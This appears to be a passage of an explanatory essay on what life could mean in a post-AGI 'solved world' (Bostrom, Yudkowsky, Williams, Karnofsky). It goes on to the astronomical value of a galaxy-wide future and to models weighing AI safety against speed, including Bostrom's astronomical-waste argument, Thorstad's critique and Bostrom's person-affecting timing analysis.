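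### When nobody needs a job

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for a world in which machines do all the paid work but people still have good reasons to do things for themselves. He thinks such a world would need a leisure culture, in which schools taught children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation rather than preparing them for jobs. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) finds this part of the book persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples of people who lived this way.

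So far, people have mostly chosen more goods over more leisure. Keynes predicted almost a century ago that growth would leave people scarcely needing to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that working time has fallen by perhaps 25%, and that people have spent much of the extra income trying to outdo their neighbours. Status would still be scarce if machines did all the work, but he doesn't expect competition for it to bring jobs back. A billionaire might still want a longer yacht than his rival's, but he couldn't earn the money for it by working if AI did every job better and more cheaply.

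Studies of people who already live without work have mixed results. Losing a job makes people much less satisfied with life, by more than the lost income can explain. Retirement has no consistent effect. Long-term unemployed Germans become more satisfied when they retire, although their days and incomes hardly change. This suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. In Sweden, winners of large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives a decade later.

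These findings are mildly encouraging, but they are weak evidence about a society where nobody is expected to work. Retirees have a career behind them, most lottery winners keep their jobs, and everyone in these studies lived among people who worked. They could also cook for a friend or teach a grandchild to read, and know that their help made a difference.

### When machines are better at leisure too

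In what Bostrom calls deep redundancy, people would no longer have any practical reason to do things themselves, because a machine could always do them better. Hammerton's examples are tiny robots that exercise the body during sleep and brain editing that installs a new skill without study. Chace, another reviewer, says pastimes such as shopping, gardening and collecting antiques would come to feel pointless.

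Even raising children might become redundant. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom suggesting that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute parent. Parents who insisted on raising their child themselves would then be slightly harming the child.

Bostrom compares chores such as earning the rent and brushing teeth to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He asks whether people without chores would collapse into contented "pleasure blobs".

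AGI that cured diseases and made energy cheap would bring only shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy requires far more advanced technology, and Cuthbertson writes that it could be years or millennia away. Chace finds a solved world implausible because every problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones. But new problems would give people a purpose only if people could help solve them, and a superintelligence might be better at that too.

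### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom's first answer is pleasure. He told Clearer Thinking that this was intellectually uninteresting but might be the most important answer, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He adds "experience texture", which means enjoying something that deserves attention, such as a beautiful object or a deep truth.

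People could have both without doing anything, so he adds activities and "artificial purpose", meaning goals that people adopt for the sake of pursuing them. Golfers, for example, want to get a ball into eighteen holes using only clubs, and carrying it there by hand would defeat the point. People in a solved world could set themselves goals with similar rules, including a rule against asking the AI for help.

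Some people would find such goals fake. Bostrom thinks they could get real purposes from one another. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to write the speech for his wedding herself. A machine might write a better speech, but it couldn't give Ben what he wants. Traditions work similarly, since a family that had robots perform its rituals would hardly be keeping up its traditions.

Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. Hunger, illness and injustice rightly take up most of people's attention while they last. He compares them to the sun, and the quiet values to stars that can't be seen until it sets.

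Whether all this makes a life meaningful depends on what meaning requires. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a person has to produce something of value, which nobody in a solved world could do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and develops a theory of meaning that allows for this. Hammerton considers the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other.

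### Do invented stakes count?

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, sorts Bostrom's suggestions by how strict a person is about cheating. People who object only to drug-like bliss could spend their time appreciating art. People who want the possibility of failure could climb Everest. A machine that could carry them up needn't spoil the climb, since climbers today could hire a helicopter.

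People who want to make a difference are harder to satisfy. Person A could pledge to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, which would give B someone to save. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky.

Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would ever lift, the result of a weightlifting contest would be largely known beforehand. Chess offers some comfort, since people still play and watch it even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. But nobody knows in advance which of two human players will win, and he worries about a world where they would.

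He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones where the machines don't operate and a climber who falls really dies. But a climber lying in a crevasse might beg for rescue. If the machines come, the danger was never quite real, and if they don't, a society that could easily save a life has chosen not to.

The demand for real stakes raises a moral problem because somebody usually has to be in real danger. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky imagines a researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning and making friends along the way, when an alien offers one for thirty dollars. He says the researcher should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs the fun of solving the problem. A doctor who cared about the patients would want the disease to end, even if that left the doctor with nothing to do.

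Losing this kind of purpose might also matter less than people expect. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky notes that most people today don't save lives at work, and his impression is that those who do aren't noticeably more fulfilled.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Yudkowsky worked on the same problem fifteen years before Bostrom's book, in his Fun Theory sequence, a series of posts from 2008 and 2009. He summarised it in *31 Laws of Fun*, which advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture an ordinary day after people have got used to it. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but might be bored two months later.

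Yudkowsky mainly suggests replacing drudgery with better challenges instead of abolishing effort. In *High Challenge*, he considers the common answer that people freed from work could play computer games. Games take effort too. If people removed that effort as well, by writing programs to help players through the hard parts or, more simply, by making the games easy, they would end up sitting in front of a screen that said "YOU WIN".

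He concludes that a good life needs some goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve. Curing cancer is a fine goal for now, but it can't occupy a civilisation for ever, because someone will eventually achieve it. He also wants the effort to be real. A runner, for instance, must have a serious chance of losing and must win by running rather than by pressing a button.

Life would also need novelty, which *31 Laws of Fun* links to intelligence. As people become cleverer, they get bored sooner because they learn faster, but they can also take on problems they couldn't understand before. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become cleverer fast enough to make sense of their past experiences, but not so fast that they can't absorb their new intelligence.

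He gives equal weight to control over one's own life. He thinks people should be able to plan their own futures and do interesting things with their minds and bodies, or with tools they understand. Most people also dislike being overshadowed, so he would keep vastly superior minds from competing with them. He suggests that AI could set fair, stable rules for everyone and then leave individual lives alone.

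Bostrom's deep redundancy arises because a machine could always do the job better. Yudkowsky's answer is to keep machines out of some jobs. Parents could then go on bringing up their children, but somebody would have to decide when a machine's help becomes interference. Keeping AI out of medicine, for example, would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

Making the machine optional is not enough either. Yudkowsky argues that a shortcut can make a challenge feel less real even to people who refuse to take it. This is a problem for Bostrom's artificial purposes, since golfers in a solved world would always know that they could have asked the AI instead. The problem is probably worse for some people than for others, since plenty of people enjoy crosswords even when the answers are printed at the back.

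### Would an endless life become tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that living for ever would be unbearable, although he thought death is normally bad for the person who dies. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) explains both claims through what Williams called categorical desires, which don't depend on assuming that one will stay alive. A hungry woman wants lunch only on the assumption that she will be alive to need it, whereas a desire to finish a novel gives her a reason to go on living.

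Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has drunk an elixir and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything. Williams thought anyone in her position would face a dilemma:

- If her character stays the same, everything that could interest a person like her will eventually have happened to her.
- If her character keeps changing, the woman who lives on will care about different things, and it is unclear why Elina should want to become her.

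John Martin Fischer, another philosopher, replied that some pleasures, such as good food and music, are repeatable, so people don't run out of reasons to enjoy them. The podcast Mortality Matters agrees that something good in itself can keep its value when repeated, but argues that Fischer overestimates how many projects would remain unfinished if people had unlimited time.

Bostrom similarly suggests, in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. This is a good answer to the worry that life would become unpleasant. It is less clear that tea could provide categorical desires, since few people would say they live for it.

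People in a solved world could also edit their minds so that they never felt bored. Bostrom thinks this would only partly solve the problem, because a life can be boring even if the person living it never feels bored. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in a Greg Egan novel who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them.

The other half of the dilemma looks weaker, because people already survive large changes in what they care about. A woman of forty has few of the desires she had at five, and hardly anyone thinks of growing up as a kind of death. Over a million years, though, gradual change might leave nothing of the original person. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* predicts that people would want to change anyway, and criticises Bostrom for imagining inhabitants who are still recognisably human.

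Even if Williams is right that living for ever would become boring, this is a weak objection to AGI optimism, because the prospect of boredom after a thousand years is a poor reason to die at eighty. Amodei forecast a lifespan of about 150 years. With better medicine, people could live for as long as they found life worthwhile and then stop.

### Why utopias repel people

Häggström suspects in *Full speed ahead!* that most readers would respond to Bostrom's scenarios with "yuck". Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future, reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that he asked several hundred people to rate descriptions of other utopias, which he had collected or written. None averaged as much as 4 out of 5. But in *Visualizing Utopia*, he gives scores of at least 4.5 for statements describing single improvements, such as "no one goes hungry". People seem to agree much more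 about which evils to remove than about what a good life would look like without them.

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, and alien because they are so far from the life readers know. He thinks they also sound homogeneous, because a vivid description has to show somebody's day, and most readers, who wouldn't enjoy that day, imagine having to live it too. When he read a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community with a four-hour working day and plenty of tennis, he pictured fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

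This suspicion has a good historical basis. Some of the worst regimes of the twentieth century believed they were building paradise and killed people who stood in the way.

The usual reply is to let people choose among many utopias. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which anyone unhappy with one community could leave and join or start another. Karnofsky's most popular description of utopia was similar: people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. But abstract freedom is hard to picture, so this kind of utopia tends to be acceptable without being inspiring.

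Karnofsky's own version has a waiting room with four doors. One leads to today's world without evils such as disease and hunger, another to constant bliss, and two to worlds in between, where people compete over art, games and science. People choose a door and a rule for when they can reconsider. They might keep the right to leave at any moment, or forget that they can leave and find themselves back in the waiting room after ten years. Anyone can design another world and add it to the options.

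This answers most of the objection that a single blueprint would suppress variety, but the waiting room needs its own rules, which would be a small blueprint because they would apply to everyone. Somebody has to decide when children born behind a door may leave, and whether to rescue people who are suffering and have chosen to forget that they can leave.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries more that descriptions of utopia are too modest than that they are unattractive. In an example he borrows from Bostrom, apes consider whether to evolve into humans and list unlimited bananas as an advantage. Humans do have the bananas, but an ape couldn't have imagined music or mathematics. Carlsmith thinks our failure to describe a perfect society is very little evidence about how good a society could be.

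His positive argument is that the best moments of people's lives, such as falling in love or being overwhelmed by beauty, show that experience can be at least that good. Human brains run on about 20 watts, and fairly small differences in chemistry separate misery from joy, so he thinks it very unlikely that people have come near the physical limit of how good experience can be.

The argument makes it plausible that some experiences could be much better than any human has had. It gives less support to the idea that a whole life could consist of them, since the best moments may be valuable partly because they are rare. Carlsmith suggests that if the argument fails, the most likely reason is that human values are too small, so that people couldn't care about anything much deeper than what they have now. He thinks people today should protect the chance of utopia and leave its design to a wiser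 and safer civilisation.

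## How much is a galaxy-wide future worth, and why does that favour safety over speed?

Carlsmith's advice to protect the chance of utopia matters more the larger that utopia could be. According to a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum, about 10^16 (10 quadrillion) people could still live even if humanity never left Earth, because the planet should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. A civilisation that spread into space could be far larger, since the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars and there are billions of other galaxies.

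### How a civilisation could spread

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how people could begin to settle every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, such as making things that copy themselves, and that they will be able to automate any task. AGI with capable robots would satisfy the second assumption.

Their plan starts on Mercury, where machines lay out a square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and throw the material into orbit around the sun. Other machines there turn it into mirrors and generators, which beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into working collectors, the whole planet is used up after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that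 captures much of the sun's light.

The swarm powers launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build copies of itself and eventually another swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose the replicator weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Nearly all the rest of the probe's mass is fuel for slowing down, and a fission rocket needs about 31 tonnes to slow those 30 grams from half the speed of light.

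| Rocket | Speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass | Galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

These figures include spare probes, two per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, where hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe. Each probe flies straight to its galaxy, since a longer trip between galaxies takes more time but hardly any more energy. On arrival, the replicators send a second wave to the stars around them.

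The engineering is much less certain than the arithmetic. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from rock, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their fission engine may be their least conservative assumption. But the plan could still work if some estimates were badly wrong. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy for the three kinds of rocket would take between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is short compared with journeys of millions or billions of years. Biological humans would find such journeys very hard, so the travellers would probably be machines. If computers could run human minds, a gram of diamond could in principle store the minds of everyone in Britain.

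Armstrong and Sandberg expect the necessary technology within the next few millennia. Hassabis's hope that people will begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030 therefore depends on AGI doing an enormous amount of engineering very quickly.

### What is already out of reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything sent from Earth today to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving now can reach only galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. There are about 20 billion of them, less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, because it would get a tenth as far and volume depends on the cube of distance.

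About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or thousands of stars every second, but this annual loss is only one part in five billion of the reachable total. Waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Milky Way and its 54 nearest companions would still be within reach.

Ord assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, but recent measurements have cast some doubt on this. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted a simple model of changing dark energy to a large galaxy survey and other data. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually collapse, although it doesn't collapse in the single best-fitting version. Schilling (2026), in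 *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a "Big Crunch" a remote possibility. Gialamas's result doesn't include a date for the collapse. If it were ten billion years away, a year's delay would still reduce what a civilisation could do before then by only a few parts in ten billion.

### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Bostrom had already estimated how many people could be living around those unused stars. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers just the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to have 10^13 stars. He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and he allows 10^17 operations per second for a human brain. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

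10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per star ÷ 10^17 operations per brain = 10^38

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century is about 3.2 billion seconds, so that is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

This assumes that a simulated mind would be a person with experiences, which many people doubt. Bostrom therefore gives a second figure for biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

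He intended both figures as low estimates. His later ones, as the EA Forum reports them, cover 10^18 to 10^20 stars and total around 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 digital ones. Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that such estimates describe how many people could exist, not how many to expect. The expected number also depends on the chance that anyone reaches the stars and wants to fill them. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which alignment alone might not guarantee.

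### Why the argument turns towards safety

Bostrom sets out an argument for hurry based on these numbers, but rejects it because it leaves out the chance that settlement never happens. The argument is that if bringing settlement forward by one second creates 10^29 lives, hardly any charity could do as much good as slightly speeding up a laboratory's work. But an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, would take away every second of that future.

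Suppose humanity has a probability p of reaching the stars and would then flourish there for T years. Waiting D years first uses up a fraction D/T of the prize. If the wait also makes success one percentage point more likely, it is worthwhile as long as

(p + 0.01) × (1 − D/T) > p

If T is a billion years, the two sides balance at a delay of 10 million years when success was already 99% likely, and at nearly 20 million when it was 50% likely. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He tells utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare, to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

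The figure of 10^38 lives doesn't affect the result, because a more valuable future increases the losses from delay and from failure in the same proportion. The trade between speed and safety therefore depends on how long that future lasts. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gives a similar comparison, based partly on a 2013 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A decade's delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of catastrophe loses a thousandth of it in expectation, which is a million times as much.

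Bostrom's paper opens with suns illuminating empty rooms. Ord's figures suggest that the energy wasted this way is small compared with what remains. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter towards a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilisation that learned to do this could get far more energy from the remaining matter than it had lost by arriving late.

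The argument gives AGI optimists their main reason to put alignment first. If AGI is the way to reach other stars but might also destroy everyone, then the more valuable they think a galaxy-wide future would be, the more they stand to lose by building AGI carelessly. Good used the size of the benefits to justify spending money on the machine, but he was comparing some chance of building it with none. Once people expect somebody to build it eventually, the choice is between building it sooner and building it more safely.

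Realistic delays are far shorter than 10 million years, so the argument works even if the future is much smaller than Bostrom assumed. A ten-year pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the good future lasted more than about a thousand years. This matters because several objections enormously reduce the value of the far future but still leave a thousand years of it.

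### Do possible people count, and do they add up?

Bostrom's argument relies on the impersonal view, which gives full weight to the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Many people reject this view because they think it is important to improve people's lives but see no duty to create more happy people. On person-affecting views that count only people alive today, delay could be very bad because many of them would die waiting.

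Giving possible people less weight than actual ones does little to avoid the conclusion. At a millionth of the weight, they would still count for as much as 10^32 actual lives per century. A critic has to give them practically no weight to escape the conclusion, and then has trouble explaining why it would be wrong to leave a ruined planet to people born in 2200.

The argument also depends on adding up welfare across lives, so a good life counts for just as much when there are already trillions of others. Bostrom says welfare can include friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure. He accepts that some goods, such as diversity, might grow more slowly than population, but replies that the argument requires only one significant part of what matters to grow in proportion to population.

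One could deny even that by supposing that a population's value grows with the number of digits in its size. Going from 10^10 people to 10^38 would then multiply value by less than four, so settling the galaxy would be only a modest improvement on a good life on Earth. But safety would still matter more than speed, because a bad end would cut off all later years, however many people lived in each.

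Discounting is a stronger objection to putting safety ahead of speed. Economists often give future benefits less weight only because they come later, a practice called pure time preference. At a rate of 1% a year, the whole future is worth about a hundred times the present year. Cutting risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year, rather than the 10 million years it would justify without discounting.

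Bostrom says his conclusion can survive some discounting, but it couldn't survive this much. The usual reply is that the discounting is unjustified. At 1% a year, a person living a thousand years from now would matter less than one twenty-thousandth as much as someone alive today, and it is hard to see why a date of birth should make such a difference. Most philosophers who have written on the question seem to find pure time preference hard to defend. A much better reason to discount the far future is that humanity may not be there to enjoy it.

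### Will the danger ever pass?

Bostrom compares a delay with the lifespan of galaxies, which assumes that a civilisation that survives its present dangers will last for an extremely long time. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts expected value, the impersonal view and adding up welfare, but argues that people who think the risk is high should place less value on reducing it.

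His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future after this century's risk is taken into account is

v × (1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to survive four centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would guarantee one century, with another four expected after it, making five in total. Even perfect safety this century would therefore add only one century, because the risk returns in the next.

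Adding growth raises the value of cutting risk, but by much less when the risk is high, because a species in constant danger is unlikely to reach the later, more valuable centuries. A civilisation spreading in all directions at a fixed speed fills space in proportion to the cube of time, so Thorstad lets the value of each century grow in the same way. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times as much as the present century at a 20% risk, and 75 million times as much at a 0.2% risk. In the simplest model, which has no growth, a given proportional cut is worth the same whether the risk is high or low.

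Pessimists can avoid this with what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that the danger is high now because technology has advanced faster than wisdom, but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calculates how much it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth if the hypothesis is true, assuming no growth and a 20% risk per century while the danger lasts.

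| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend with someone who faces it each day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

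Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so soon or so far. Spreading to other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but he quotes Ord's estimates that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century is one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six from all causes. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia.

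*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post responding to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a standard estimate of extinction risk, 0.1% a year, is at least ten times too high. The post also quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. Even a 10% chance that the danger passes for good would preserve a tenth of the enormous value that Bostrom describes.

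Another reply uses Bostrom's figures. He estimates that computers around a single star could run 10^25 minds, about a million billion times the present population, and Armstrong and Sandberg think a Dyson swarm could take only decades to build. If civilisation lasted just one century after that, it would contain vastly more life than all of history. Thorstad's growth models don't include such a jump in population. He would probably object to adding one, since he points out that demographers expect the human population to shrink. The jump also depends on simulated minds being people.

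But a huge population isn't enough to justify the 10-million-year delay, because the future must also be long. AGI optimists can argue that AI itself could end the time of perils, an argument Thorstad explicitly sets aside. An aligned superintelligence might detect every engineered virus, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. If that brought the risk down to 0.01% per century, the future would last about a million years on average, and lowering the risk now by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

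Nobody knows whether aligned AGI would have this effect. It could also make new weapons possible, and a system able to prevent every danger would itself be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. But someone who expects aligned AGI to bring a lasting utopia already believes that the danger will pass. They can't use Thorstad's argument against caution without giving up much of the utopia they expect.

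### Tiny chances of enormous value

When the stakes are as large as Bostrom's numbers, even an extremely small chance of preventing extinction can outweigh a certain benefit. If a donation had one chance in 10^24 of preventing extinction, and so saving 10^38 lives, it would save 10^14 lives in expectation, many more than the number of people who have ever lived. Judged by expected value, it would be better than a donation that was certain to save a million children. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many of them think it is a reason to distrust expected-value calculations when the probabilities are tiny.

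The objection is serious for an individual donor, whose effect on extinction risk may be that small. It is much weaker when applied to the choice between speed and safety, because a leading laboratory or a government might change the risk from AI by whole percentage points, and people routinely take precautions against risks of that size. Beckstead's point also means that the probability of a very long future needn't be tiny. And since the number of lives cancels out of the comparison, the case for preferring a safer AGI ten years later doesn't depend on multiplying by 10^38.

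### Is somebody already there?

Bostrom limited his count to one supercluster partly because other civilisations might have settled more distant regions by the time humans arrived. Armstrong and Sandberg apply their own plan in reverse to estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes to Earth. Probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If they left five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, they could have come from 388 million.

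No probes from other galaxies seem to have arrived, which makes the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens) much harder to resolve. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping found earlier models too complicated and built one with three main quantities: how often galaxies begin to send out probes, how fast the probes travel, and when the first ones appeared.

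One explanation is that intelligent life hardly ever evolves, in which case most of the reachable galaxies may be empty. Another is that it usually destroys itself before leaving its home planet. The second would be bad news, because humanity hasn't yet passed that stage, and it would strengthen the case for safety.

The empty sky is weaker evidence against expanding civilisations than it looks, because fast-moving ones are hard to see coming. Ord calculates that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth when its first light arrived. At close to light speed, it would arrive almost as soon as astronomers noticed it. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) finds that almost any plausible sighting would mean some limit on humanity's own expansion.

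Alien civilisations would leave fewer stars for humanity to settle. On the impersonal view, they would also make losing those stars less tragic, because aliens living good lives there would count just as much as humans would. But they wouldn't give humanity much reason to hurry. If two civilisations were expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay by one would move their eventual border by about half a light year, out of millions or billions.

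### When waiting is dangerous

So far, waiting has had only one cost, a slightly smaller or shorter future. In reality people would spend the delay exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that an aligned AGI might have removed. A delay then lowers existential risk overall only if

reduction in AI risk > yearly risk from everything AGI would have prevented × years of delay

If the other dangers added up to 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause would have to make AGI more than one percentage point safer to be worthwhile. At 0.01% a year, the threshold would be a tenth of a point. If natural disasters were the only other danger, Ord's estimate of one in ten thousand per century would lower it to one part in 100,000. So a person can accept Bostrom's claims about value and still want AGI quickly, if they think the world without it is dangerous enough.

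Faster progress isn't automatically beneficial either. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines all progress, in safety as well as in dangerous technology, arriving a year early. If an outside event such as an asteroid fixes the date of humanity's end, people gain a year at the final, better quality of life. If progress itself leads to a fatal invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and people lose a year. Likewise, delaying everything by a year would postpone a fatal invention but wouldn't make anyone more likely to survive it. A slowdown reduces the risk only if alignment research continues while work on AI capabilities is delayed.

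Slower growth could even prolong the danger. In a model that Thorstad discusses, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner divides the economy into a sector that makes consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and one that makes safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, they care less about extra goods and more about staying alive to enjoy their wealth, so they move workers and research into safety. Under a range of conditions, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. A poorer society would take longer to reach that decline.

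Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that risk will eventually fall, but he has two objections that apply to AI in particular. First, the risk from superintelligence comes mainly from advances in technology rather than from how much people consume, so it may not follow the same curve. Second, the model assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, but every country and company would prefer somebody else to pay for it, so a richer world may not spend enough to become safer.

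## What if only people alive today count?

If only people alive today matter, delay looks much worse than it does in Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might have saved most of them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out when someone who thinks only people alive today count should want superintelligence to arrive. Häggström writes that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

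*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adopts a person-affecting view and considers only how long and how well existing people live. Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he added that other important factors would affect which date was best all things considered, and that his planned analysis of extinction risk might never get done.

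### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but someone who refuses to play roulette loses nothing. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it. The right choice depends on how risky the operation is, how much life it would add, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

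His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and illnesses that kill 20-year-olds.

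If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. That is true for any x below 97%. The general rule is to launch if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes m0 1/40, and one of 1,400 years makes m1 1/1,400.

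The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years, and 67% if those years were also twice as good as life is now.

### How long to wait

A real patient could also postpone the operation until surgeons got better at it. In Bostrom's second model, the risk of catastrophe, p, therefore falls steadily as safety research advances.

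Suppose research is reducing the risk at a rate r. Waiting a year lowers it by about r × p. But each person has a chance m0 of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. In return, people get to live the year they spend waiting, which is worth m1, because one year is 1/1,400 of the long life at stake. Waiting therefore pays as long as

r × p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1

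Roughly, people should wait while the yearly fall in the risk is larger than their yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. The two sides balance when

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same threshold by writing out life expectancy for every possible launch date and finding the maximum.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while the loss from waiting is only about 1.2 points. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches 18.6%, after 9.4 years. Launching immediately would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting until then raises that to about 910, even though a fifth of them die before the launch.

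So even someone who cares only about people alive today should sometimes want to delay the launch by nearly a decade. Launching after that delay would still carry almost a one-in-five risk of killing everyone.

The 97% is the formula's threshold when r is zero, meaning that waiting doesn't make superintelligence any safer. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%. At 10% a year it is 19%, and at 50% a year it is 3%. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is very high. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the results and found one mistake: with a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.

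In this model, if success is at least 50% likely, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of five to ten months. *Astronomical Waste* put the figure at over 10 million years. Most of the difference arises because a year's delay gives an individual a 2.5% chance of missing all the benefits, but takes very little from a civilisation that could last a billion years.

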